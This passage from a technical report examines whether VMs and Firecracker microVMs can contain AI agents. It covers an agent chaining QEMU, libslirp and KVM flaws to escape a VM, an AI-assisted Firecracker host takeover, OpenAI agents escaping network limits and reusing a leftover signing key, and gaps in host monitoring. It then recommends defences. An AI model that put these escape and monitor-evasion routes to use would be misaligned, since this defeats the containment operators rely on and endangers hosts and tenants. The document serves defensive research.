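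In the second round, the agent turned to libslirp, a library that gives QEMU guests a network connection. Debian 12 still supplied version 4.7.0, which contained a known flaw, CVE-2026-9539. The agent combined this flaw with another that libslirp's developers had fixed without requesting a CVE number, which let it read and write host memory of its choice.

For the third round, the engineer built QEMU with only the features the guest needed. The agent then found these four flaws:

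- QEMU did not check whether one of its memory mappings overlapped the memory reserved for system management mode, a processor mode with more power than the guest kernel.
- KVM could reuse a shadow page that no longer matched the guest's own tables.
- KVM could also keep using an outdated role for a shadow page after the guest had switched to 4 KB pages, much as in Januscape. This gave the guest write access to 2 MB of host memory.
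- libslirp made a mistake when it reassembled packet fragments with headers of different lengths, and copied data from beyond the end of the packet.

Developers had already fixed only one of the four flaws, the outdated role. Debian's kernel lacked the fix because nobody had recognised the problem as a security flaw.

The agent found four more flaws that it didn't use in the end, and two of them show that removing devices and restricting file access can block attacks. A buffer overflow in QEMU's display code was useless because the guest had no display. A known flaw in CUPS, the host's printing service, let the agent overwrite files as root, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can use, blocked CUPS from accessing the agent's target file. Another QEMU flaw could only crash QEMU or corrupt a small amount of its data, and a flaw in libslirp was less reliable than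 the attack through KVM.

### How much help did the agent have?

The agent worked for hours without guidance, dropped approaches that failed and kept a log of its findings. But the conditions were easier than in a commercial sandbox.

The agent ran outside the guest and logged in to it over SSH. The engineer chose this setup because escape attempts might crash the guest, and accepted that the agent might cheat because anyone could check the final exploit for that. An agent outside the guest may also be able to learn more about the host. This one knew that the host's kernel was vulnerable to Januscape and that the host's processor protections were off. An agent confined to a Firecracker guest would have less information, since such a guest leaked no host facts in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's checks.

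The engineer also restarted the computer by hand whenever the agent froze it. In a commercial service, freezing the host would end the attack and alert the operator. An attacker with several accounts could try again on another host, but each failure would leave evidence.

The host ran with `mitigations=off`, a kernel setting that disables protections against Spectre and similar attacks. The agent tried to read host memory with such an attack but found the results too unreliable, so the setting probably didn't affect the outcome.

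Nested virtualisation mattered more. Januscape froze the host through a flaw in shadow paging. Linux uses NPT by default on Zen 3 processors, and KVM then needs shadow paging only for nested guests, so the guest almost certainly had nesting enabled. Both KVM flaws in the third round were also in shadow paging. Setting nested=0 would therefore probably have blocked the first round's attack and broken the third round's chain, though the agent might have found another way out in the third round. It would not have stopped the second round's libslirp attack.

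### What held when the agent attacked Firecracker?

Trail of Bits briefly reports that it also ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent froze the host through other Linux kernel flaws, all of which the kernel's developers had already fixed, but it did not escape the virtual machine. The engineer thought it might have escaped with more time and called Firecracker "a substantially harder target".

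Firecracker kept the agent from reading the host's file but did not prevent the host from freezing. On a commercial server, the same freeze would have stopped every tenant's microVM. A crash can also be the first sign of a flaw that an attacker could develop into an escape, as happened with Januscape in the first QEMU round.

The QEMU results help explain why Firecracker was harder. The table shows how many flaws the agent found or used in all three rounds.

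| Component | Flaws | Does Firecracker rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU | 3 | No |
| libslirp | 4 | No; it uses a tap device |
| CUPS | 1 | No, but a guest may reach it if the host accepts connections from guests |
| KVM | 3, all in shadow paging | Yes, but its guests usually can't reach shadow paging |

Seven of the eleven flaws were in QEMU and libslirp, which a Firecracker host doesn't need. Both escapes depended on these components, and no chain in the test escaped through KVM flaws alone. Firecracker's own device code can contain similar mistakes, as Anthropic's discovery of CVE-2026-5747 showed.

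Because libslirp is a user-space network stack, it would have kept the guest's packets away from the flaw behind PwnEscape. But it ran inside QEMU's own process, so its flaws exposed QEMU's memory.

PwnEscape also shows that the agent's failure proves little about Firecracker's security. That flaw was still unfixed in August and affected both old and new kernels. If the Firecracker guest in the test had a network card, the agent probably missed a way to escape.

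Other researchers used that escape route soon afterwards, in the laboratory attack that gave pwn.ai root on a Firecracker host. Yibelo reports in *Firecracker VM Escape* that Firecracker kept running and the guest still accepted SSH connections, so an operator watching only for crashes would not have noticed the attack.

### What did Vercel's $1 million challenge find?

The bounty programme through which Yibelo found PwnEscape was a public challenge that Vercel ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026. It covered both the microVM and the host's firewall, and the rewards depended on severity:

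| Severity | Reward per report |
|---|---|
| Critical | $25,000 to $50,000 |
| High | $10,000 to $25,000 |
| Medium | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Low | $1,000 to $5,000 |

The total pool was $1 million, enough for 20 reports at the highest rate. Researchers had to demonstrate each flaw on a live sandbox, and Vercel did not pay for flaws identified only by reading code.

According to Yibelo, PwnEscape was the only critical finding in Vercel's final tally. Vercel called it the most important report of the programme. Firerun relays a report that PwnEscape earned the full $50,000. Yibelo's team said it could find no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox.

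AI did much of the work on the critical finding, but people directed it. Yibelo's team found the underlying flaw within three days. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general OpenAI model, analysed the kernel's source code and explored possible attacks. The researchers chose the questions and targets, and told The Hacker News that they checked the interesting results on their own machines. Their software recorded hypotheses and failed attempts so that later sessions could build on earlier ones. The team had already attacked KVM for Google's kvmCTF contest. The result therefore shows what a model can do when experts direct it, but not that it would have found the flaw alone.

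Before the challenge, Vercel ran a less supervised test. Its chief technology officer had a model with no safeguards attack the sandbox. The model was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. It did not escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built its own virtual machine to test its ideas, and wrote a fuzzer, which is how a competent researcher would begin.

Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, hoped the challenge would show "what frontier models can and cannot do" (quoted in The Stack's *Vercel puts 1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox*). A bounty can't really show that, because it records successes but nobody has to report how many models tried and failed, how long they ran or how much people helped them.

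The lack of other critical findings is also weak evidence that the sandbox has no other serious flaws, because a researcher who discovered a new escape through KVM could earn five times Vercel's maximum reward by reporting it to Google instead. PwnEscape didn't qualify for Google's reward because the flaw was in the network code.

A bounty can miss serious flaws. In October, AIR made public a leak past Vercel's firewall that relied on a specially made digital certificate. According to Smalley, AIR believed the flaw had existed for a long time, so it was probably there throughout the challenge, which explicitly covered such leaks.

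Low payouts are common in bug bounties. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, by the security company Sophos, says that the company offered up to $80,000 for a flaw in 2025 and had about 420 participants. It paid $59,400 for more than 52 reports, an average of less than $1,150 each. Sophos also says that AI has greatly worsened the old problem of invalid reports. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports in January 2026 because of this problem.

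### A benchmark for containers

A benchmark can repeat the same attack under controlled conditions, which neither Trail of Bits nor Vercel did. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark in which a model has a shell in a container and must retrieve a file from outside it. The container sits inside an outer sandbox with no known flaws, so a model that escapes the container is still confined.

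The researchers deliberately build weaknesses into the inner layer. Some are configuration errors or excessive privileges, and others are flaws in the kernel or in the software that manages containers. The models could find and exploit such weaknesses.

This is good evidence against relying on a badly configured or outdated container. It is much weaker evidence about microVMs, where most such weaknesses would get an attacker no further than the guest. Exploiting a weakness the testers planted is also easier than finding a new flaw in KVM or Firecracker. The paper dates from March 2026, and its original tests used models older than GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, so both the successes and the failures it records may understate what later models can do.

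### How agents exploit the patch gap

Most of the flaws in the first two QEMU rounds were old news to the developers who had fixed them. They still worked because a fix has to pass through several stages before it protects anyone:

1. The developers add the fix to the program's main source code, where anyone can read it.
2. Maintainers copy it into the older versions that they still support.
3. The Linux distribution builds and tests a new package.
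4. The operator installs the package and, for a kernel, usually restarts the host.

An attacker can start at the first stage by comparing the code before and after the change. Few attackers used to read thousands of such changes because it took so much skilled labour. An agent can do it routinely, and can check the fixes against the exact versions a host runs.

The gap is longer when a fix has no CVE number, because maintainers and operators give priority to fixes that have one. A fix may lack a number because the developer who repaired the crash didn't realise that an attacker could exploit it. Both successful escapes from QEMU used a flaw of this kind. The second round used the libslirp flaw, and the third used a KVM flaw whose fix was missing from Debian's kernel. An operator could have installed every security update that Debian offered and still have been vulnerable to both.

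The same problem exposed OpenAI. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how researchers at Hacktron AI reached the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees on 25 July. Their attack relied partly on a flaw in libheif, a library that decodes images. Debian had not copied the fix into the version that OpenAI's public forum used. A second flaw, in OpenAI's login system, let them move from the forum to the employees' accounts. As proof, they used one employee's coding agent to open a pull request in OpenAI's internal code repository. The attack did not involve a virtual machine, but an operator's hosts depend on the same chain of maintainers and packages.

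Agents have also shortened the time needed to combine several flaws into one attack. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the security company XBOW combined three flaws in Chrome to escape its sandbox. According to Dolan-Gavitt, such a chain once took four people six to nine months. XBOW's first attempt with AI took two months, and its second took six days. The company sells AI security testing and benefits from the comparison, but Google paid $250,000 for the result. XBOW divided the work among many agents with narrow goals, and an attacker could do the same against a VMM.

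The six days for Chrome show that an operator can't count on having months between a public fix and a working attack. They are not an estimate for a microVM escape, because Chrome and KVM are very different. With Januscape, GPT-5.6-Cyber needed about an hour to produce something that froze the host, although Kim had already published crash code that may have helped.

Trail of Bits concludes that operators now need a distribution with rapid updates. Operators do need fixes quickly, but newer kernel versions also contain new code, which can introduce new flaws. The IPv6 fragmentation flaw, for example, affected AlmaLinux 10 but neither of its older releases. A good compromise is a long-supported kernel series whose maintainers quickly backport all relevant fixes from the mainline kernel, whether or not they have a CVE number. Operators should also be able to move sandboxes off a host and restart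 it at short notice, because the host keeps running the old kernel until it restarts.

### Can defenders use the same models to get ahead?

Defenders have already used AI to find and patch flaws on a scale that no team of people could match. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a system that searched the Linux kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user gain more privileges. Some agents looked for suspicious code and others analysed it. The system then confirmed the flaws, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them and wrote patches. One run produced patches for 948 flaws and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

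Fixing these flaws on the host helps microVMs mostly indirectly, by strengthening the jail around Firecracker. The system did not search specifically for ways to escape from a guest to the host, so the number of flaws it found is weak evidence of how many escape routes remain.

Defenders have advantages over attackers. They can get access to new models before the public does, as Trail of Bits did, and one upstream fix can protect every host that installs it. PwnEscape's discovery led Vercel to start its own investigation and warn other affected providers before the details became public. Vercel argues that defenders' current head start will not last.

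The patch gap reduces this advantage. Attackers can also learn where to look from each of the 948 patches once it is public. Maintainers have to review all the patches, distributions have to package them, and operators have to restart their hosts, while an attacker needs only one useful flaw on one host that hasn't been patched yet. AI-assisted searches therefore help operators who install fixes within days, but may leave those who wait months worse off.

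### Is it true that virtual machines won't contain capable agents?

The title of Trail of Bits' article states without qualification that a VM won't contain an AI agent. Schneier (2026) is just as blunt in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, writing "It won't work." However, the passage he quotes concerns only an "off-the-shelf VM" and leaves out the Firecracker result.

The narrower claim is well founded for a virtual machine like the engineer's. A single escape would refute the assumption that such a machine will always contain an agent, and this agent escaped twice, the second time against newly built software. The unusual conditions affect how often an agent would succeed elsewhere, but the flaws in QEMU, libslirp and KVM were real. A capable agent could get out of an ordinary QEMU guest with nested virtualization and a distribution that is slow to ship fixes.

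An agent's failure to escape from one machine proves far less than a success would. If an agent could escape from Firecracker in 30% of its attempts, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%, a tester would need 59 failures in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The attempts would have to be independent, and the result would apply only to the model, time limit and host configuration tested, so a kernel update or a better model would require new tests.

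The August test supports ranking Firecracker above QEMU, but it can't quantify the remaining risk. PwnEscape shows that this risk is more than theoretical, because experts using an AI model found a flaw that they later used to get from a Firecracker guest to root on the host. Neither source shows an agent escaping from Firecracker without expert direction, but this should not reassure operators much, because attackers can also combine people and models.

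## What limits the damage when one layer fails?

PwnEscape got past Firecracker, KVM and the jailer without exploiting any of them. AlmaLinux traces the faulty code to two changes from 2008 and 2010, so the flaw went unreported for up to 18 years. Operators should assume that similar flaws exist and design their systems so that a single flaw doesn't compromise the whole system.

| Measure | Failure it contains | Failure it leaves | Main cost |
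|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant per host | Takeover, crash or leak spreading to other tenants on the host | Theft of the host's own secrets; flaws in the control plane | Idle hardware |
| MicroVM inside a rented virtual machine | Takeover of the rented machine's kernel | Flaws in the provider's hypervisor | 10% or more of speed; extra hypervisor code |
| gVisor inside the microVM | Direct attacks from the guest kernel on KVM and Firecracker | A flaw in gVisor combined with an escape | Slower system calls; some programs fail |
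| Hosts without valuable credentials | Spread from one host to the rest of the system | Loss of the data on that host | Extra services; slower starts |
| Short host lifetimes | A lasting foothold; slow attacks | Anything the attacker can finish in time | Spare capacity; shorter sessions |
| Fast or live patching | Attacks through known flaws | Attacks through unknown flaws | Testing, staff and restarts |
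| Detection from outside the guest | Long attacks that nobody notices | Fast theft; attacks that look normal | Storage and false alarms |
| Confidential computing | A compromised host reading other guests' memory | Everything a hostile guest can do to the host | Special hardware; no ordinary snapshots |

### How much does a second layer help?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of two layers has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both layers fail is:

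0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now suppose that half of each layer's 1% risk comes from a flaw that both layers share. That flaw breaks both at once, so the chance of a double failure is at least 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% chance for independent layers. The second layer then roughly halves the risk instead of dividing it by a hundred. A second layer therefore reduces the risk much more if it runs different code from the first.

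A microVM inside a rented virtual machine may not meet that condition. Google Cloud uses a hardened hypervisor based on KVM, so a company using Firecracker there runs KVM on top of KVM. An attacker who took over the rented machine through a KVM flaw could try the same flaw on Google's hypervisor, although Google may have patched it sooner.

Nesting also exposes more hypervisor code. Every VM exit from the inner microVM goes first to the provider's hypervisor, which decides whether to pass it on to the rented machine. Ishii, Fukai and Shinagawa (2025) point out in *NecoFuzz* that this hypervisor must also check several kilobytes of state for each virtual processor against complicated rules. They built a fuzzer that generates whole virtual machines with state close to the limit of what those rules allow, and it found six previously unknown flaws in KVM, Xen and VirtualBox.

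Nesting can still protect a sandbox company's customers if each customer gets a separate rented machine. An attacker who takes over one machine's kernel then controls only that customer's sandboxes, and must break the provider's hypervisor to reach the others. InfoQ (2026) reports that before Amazon offered nesting on ordinary rented machines, many developers resorted to renting Mac computers, the cheapest physical machines available. According to AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances*, nesting now costs nothing extra on supported machines, but the customer is responsible for securing the KVM inside them. Google Cloud warns that nested guests may lose 10% or more of their speed on processor-heavy work, and possibly more on work that mainly uses the disk or network.

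gVisor makes a better second layer because its kernel shares little code with KVM or Firecracker. If an agent runs in gVisor inside a microVM, it has to break gVisor before it can control the guest kernel, which most attacks on KVM and Firecracker require. This would probably have kept PwnEscape out of the agent's direct reach too, since gVisor normally builds its packets with its own network code. Kubernetes notes that gVisor doesn't need nested virtualisation, so the operator can leave KVM's riskiest code switched off.

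The same property makes gVisor cheap to run in the cloud. According to gVisor (2026), Tencent chose it for sandboxes used in training agents, partly because it runs inside ordinary virtual machines. The article says microVMs must run on physical servers. Amazon now lets them run inside virtual machines too, but gVisor avoids the overhead of running one virtual machine inside another. However, some of the software an agent installs won't work in gVisor.

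*Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (Geiger, 2026) recommends combining virtual machines with OpenShell, an NVIDIA policy sandbox that restricts what an agent may do, because neither covers every threat. A virtual machine doesn't stop an agent from uploading files over a permitted connection, and a kernel exploit may defeat a policy sandbox that shares the host's kernel.

Red Hat (2026) compared OpenShell inside a Kata microVM with weaker set-ups. The testers ran a server alongside the agents to record every upload it received, which showed whether a prompt injection had leaked data. Operators should copy this method because it tests all the layers together. They still need an egress filter on the host.

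### Making a host less valuable to an attacker

According to AWS, Lambda originally separated tenants by giving each customer dedicated virtual machines, before Firecracker made it practical for customers to share. Giving each tenant a whole physical host is safer still, but small tenants leave most of it unused. A tenant with five sandboxes on a host with room for 300 uses less than 2% of the machine.

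Operators can get some of the benefit for less money by grouping tenants. For instance, they can keep new accounts on separate hosts from established customers and limit how many hosts any one account can use. An attacker then has fewer chances to share a host with a particular victim.

Removing credentials from hosts takes more design work, because every host has to fetch images and snapshots. The control plane can issue a token that grants access to one snapshot and expires after a few minutes, instead of a credential that grants access to all of them. It should issue these tokens only for sandboxes it has assigned to that host. An attacker who takes over the host can still read everything running there and request the snapshots of any sandboxes assigned to it later. Each sandbox start also needs an extra request, and no sandbox can start if the token service is down.

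Short host lifetimes limit how long an attacker can stay. *Behind the scenes AWS Lambda*, a set of personal notes, says Lambda's hosts have a 14-hour lease and stop accepting work as the lease runs out. The notes are a weak source for the exact number, but the design is sensible. The operator has to rebuild each host from a trusted image stored elsewhere, because a restart would keep any files the attacker had changed. Even a rebuild doesn't cancel stolen credentials or stop the attacker from using the same flaw again.

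A host has to last as long as the guests it accepts. AWS lets its Lambda MicroVMs exist for up to eight hours, including paused time, so a host with a 14-hour life could accept an eight-hour session only in its first six hours. A new host also doesn't guarantee a new guest for every task. According to AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies*, Lambda never reuses an environment for a different customer, but may reuse one for the same function version, and data can persist there for hours. Agent platforms should create a new microVM for each task if an earlier task could have taken over the old one.

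### How long does a host stay exposed?

Suppose, again for illustration, that three serious flaws become public each year and that each host stays vulnerable to each one for ten days. If those periods don't overlap, the host is exposed for 30 days a year:

3 × 10 ÷ 365 = 0.082, or about 8%

Cutting the ten days to two would reduce this to 1.6%. These percentages are not the chance of a break-in, since an attacker waiting for a flaw needs only one of those days. They also exclude the time before a flaw becomes public.

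The delay in patching often comes from the sandbox product. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Firecracker's developers had released the fix for every published flaw on the day they announced it, but that Arrakis, an open-source agent sandbox, had used the same version of its VMM, Cloud Hypervisor, for 471 days. In that time Cloud Hypervisor had 12 new releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. An operator therefore needs to check which versions a product installs.

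Installing a new kernel normally means restarting the host. *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* (Guyot, 2026) reports that hosting companies began restarting servers because of PwnEscape. An operator can avoid interrupting customers by draining the host, or sending it no new sandboxes and waiting for the current ones to finish. Moving running virtual machines to another host is faster. A commenter on Hacker News says this is easy for a plain machine with network storage, but harder for one that directly uses hardware such as a graphics processor. Firecracker users can save a snapshot and resume it on another host if the processors are compatible, though network connections may break.

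Live patching fixes the kernel without a restart. The operator loads a corrected version of the faulty function, and the kernel redirects calls to it. Linux switches each running thread to the new version once that thread is no longer using the old one, so the microVMs can keep running. The method works best for small fixes that leave the kernel's data structures unchanged. Ubuntu's short fix for Januscape looks like a good candidate.

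Someone has to prepare and test each live patch for the exact kernel build, and a bad patch can crash the host. A live kernel patch also doesn't update Firecracker. Each microVM keeps the version it started with until it ends or the operator moves it, so fixing flaws like CVE-2026-5747 still requires the operator to replace running microVMs.

### Watching from outside the guest

Monitoring software inside the guest is unreliable because an attacker with root can stop it or make it send false reports. The host can monitor activity that the attacker can't hide, such as the guest's packets, its disk use and the system calls that Firecracker makes on its behalf.

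Firecracker's unusually regular behaviour can help operators detect an attack. The kinds of system call it made did not change in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's two test jobs, so if a Firecracker process suddenly makes a different kind of call, an attacker may have taken it over. An operator would first need to record normal behaviour for much longer, because those jobs don't cover events such as taking a snapshot. Monitoring system calls would also miss operations that an attacker submits through io_uring, the feature antiTree criticised, because they don't appear as separate calls.

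PwnEscape would not have triggered such an alarm either, because Firecracker kept working normally. Once attackers have root on the host, they can also disable its monitoring. The host should therefore immediately send its logs to a machine where it can't delete them, and a network device outside the host should record the host's own connections.

Operators can, with little effort, leave a decoy credential on the host: a key with no permissions that no real program uses. If anyone tries to use it, someone has been reading the host's files. Operators should also treat an unexplained host crash as a possible attack and save the evidence before restarting, since Trail of Bits' agent froze hosts while trying to escape.

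The recent record of detection is poor. Google and AWS did not notice months of L1TF Reloaded attacks, and a customer alerted Phala before its own monitoring did. Detection also can't recover a stolen key that has already been sent out in one DNS lookup. Against fast attacks, an alarm is only useful if it triggers an automatic response, such as cutting the network connection and pausing the microVM. Pausing is better than deleting because a false alarm then delays the customer's work without destroying it.

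### What does confidential computing protect?

Confidential computing protects a guest from its host, which is the opposite of what a sandbox normally has to do. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX encrypt each guest's memory with a key that the host's software can't read. They also stop the host from secretly changing the guest's private memory or swapping its pages. A customer's server can ask for an attestation before it sends the guest a secret. The attestation is a signed report of what software the guest started with and what kind of processor it runs on.

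Suppose an attacker escapes from one microVM and becomes root on a host where the other guests have encrypted memory. The attacker can't search those guests' memory for keys or source code, as they could with ordinary microVMs. But they can:

- shut the guests down or slow them
- read any disk or network data that the guests haven't encrypted themselves
- look for side channels
- use any credentials stored on the host

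If the attacker can reach a control plane that changes the guests' start-up scripts, as at Phala, encryption may not protect the secrets either.

Encrypted memory does nothing to contain a hostile guest. The guest's VM exits still go to KVM, and the guest shares its packets and disk requests with the host through unencrypted memory. PwnEscape was a flaw in how the host handled those packets, so encrypting the attacker's memory would not have fixed it. Encryption also prevents the host from inspecting the guest's memory for signs of an attack.

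Confidential computing can also add to the attack surface. Only guests using AMD's encrypted registers could reach CVE-2021-4093, a vulnerability in KVM. Ishii and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure relies on nested virtualisation for its TDX-based confidential virtual machines.

Confidential computing is hard to combine with Firecracker, which relies on being able to read and write all of a guest's memory. Ordinary snapshots don't work because the saved pages would stay encrypted for one guest. Losing them is a serious problem for an agent platform that starts its sandboxes from shared snapshots. Confidential computing makes more sense for a customer who doesn't want to trust the provider with valuable data.

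### A developer's laptop

On a laptop, the host holds what an attacker wants, such as the developer's browser sessions, access keys and private documents. In a survey by Prasakis, 68 of 80 respondents used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a start-up community and a university course, so the result is only a rough indication. People who run agents with no sandbox will gain far more from one microVM than people who already use a sandbox will gain from a second layer.

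About 60% of the agent users had Macs, which can't run Firecracker directly because it needs Linux's KVM. Those Mac users need a product that works with Apple's virtualisation features, such as Docker Sandboxes. According to Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*, Docker Sandboxes gives each agent session a microVM with its own files and network, and can add credentials to the agent's requests from outside the microVM.

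The project folder remains a weak point if the developer shares it with the guest. An agent can change a build script there, and the script will run with the developer's full access the next time they build the project on the laptop. It is safer to give the agent a copy of the project, then review its changes before running anything outside the sandbox.

Deleting the microVM after each task and turning on automatic updates take little effort. Replacing the host often isn't practical, and few people will remove every valuable credential from their own computer. Developers who can access important production systems should run their agents on a separate machine.

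### A platform serving many customers

The operator of a public platform must assume that some customers are attackers. The operator should start by removing valuable credentials from the hosts and speeding up kernel updates, because these measures protect every tenant without restricting what agents can do.

Fast updates require spare machines. Suppose a platform can drain a tenth of its hosts at a time and allows sessions of up to eight hours. Replacing every kernel could take ten rounds of eight hours, or more than three days. Live patching could protect the remaining hosts during that time, if a suitable patch exists. Shorter sessions or more spare capacity would make the rollout faster.

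The platform can separate tenants by offering dedicated hosts to customers who will pay for them and grouping the rest by risk. A small company without its own servers can rent a virtual machine for each customer and run that customer's microVMs inside it. gVisor should be optional because many customers choose microVMs to get a complete Linux kernel. Outside detection is worthwhile here because one compromised host can expose hundreds of sandboxes, and the platform can isolate a suspicious sandbox within seconds.

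### A laboratory testing a model's hacking ability

A laboratory may have no other tenants to protect, but it asks a capable model to attack things. The model could find a flaw that nobody has reported, so patching can't be the main defence. The laboratory should arrange its systems so that the model gains almost nothing from a complete host takeover.

The best arrangement is a physical machine that the laboratory uses only for these tests, with no route to the internet or to internal systems. It should hold no valuable credentials and no answers to the test. Packages should come from a fixed copy on the machine, since OpenAI's agents escaped their network restrictions through a live package proxy. If the model runs on other servers, those servers should send commands to the test machine and collect its output through one narrow channel, and the test machine should not be able to open connections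 to them.

A second layer is easier to justify here, because a slow test matters less than an escape. gVisor inside the microVM is a good choice unless the test requires a real Linux kernel. If it does, the laboratory can run the microVM inside a different hypervisor on the same physical machine. Nesting exposes some of the outer hypervisor's code, but an attacker who breaks out of that hypervisor reaches only an isolated machine with little on it. In a rented virtual machine, the same attack could reach the cloud provider's other customers.

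Someone outside the test network should monitor it and have the authority to stop a test. The laboratory should rebuild the machine between tests, because OpenAI's later agents used a signing key that earlier ones had left behind. If the host crashes or the model touches a decoy credential, the staff should end the test and save a copy of the disk before rebuilding the machine.
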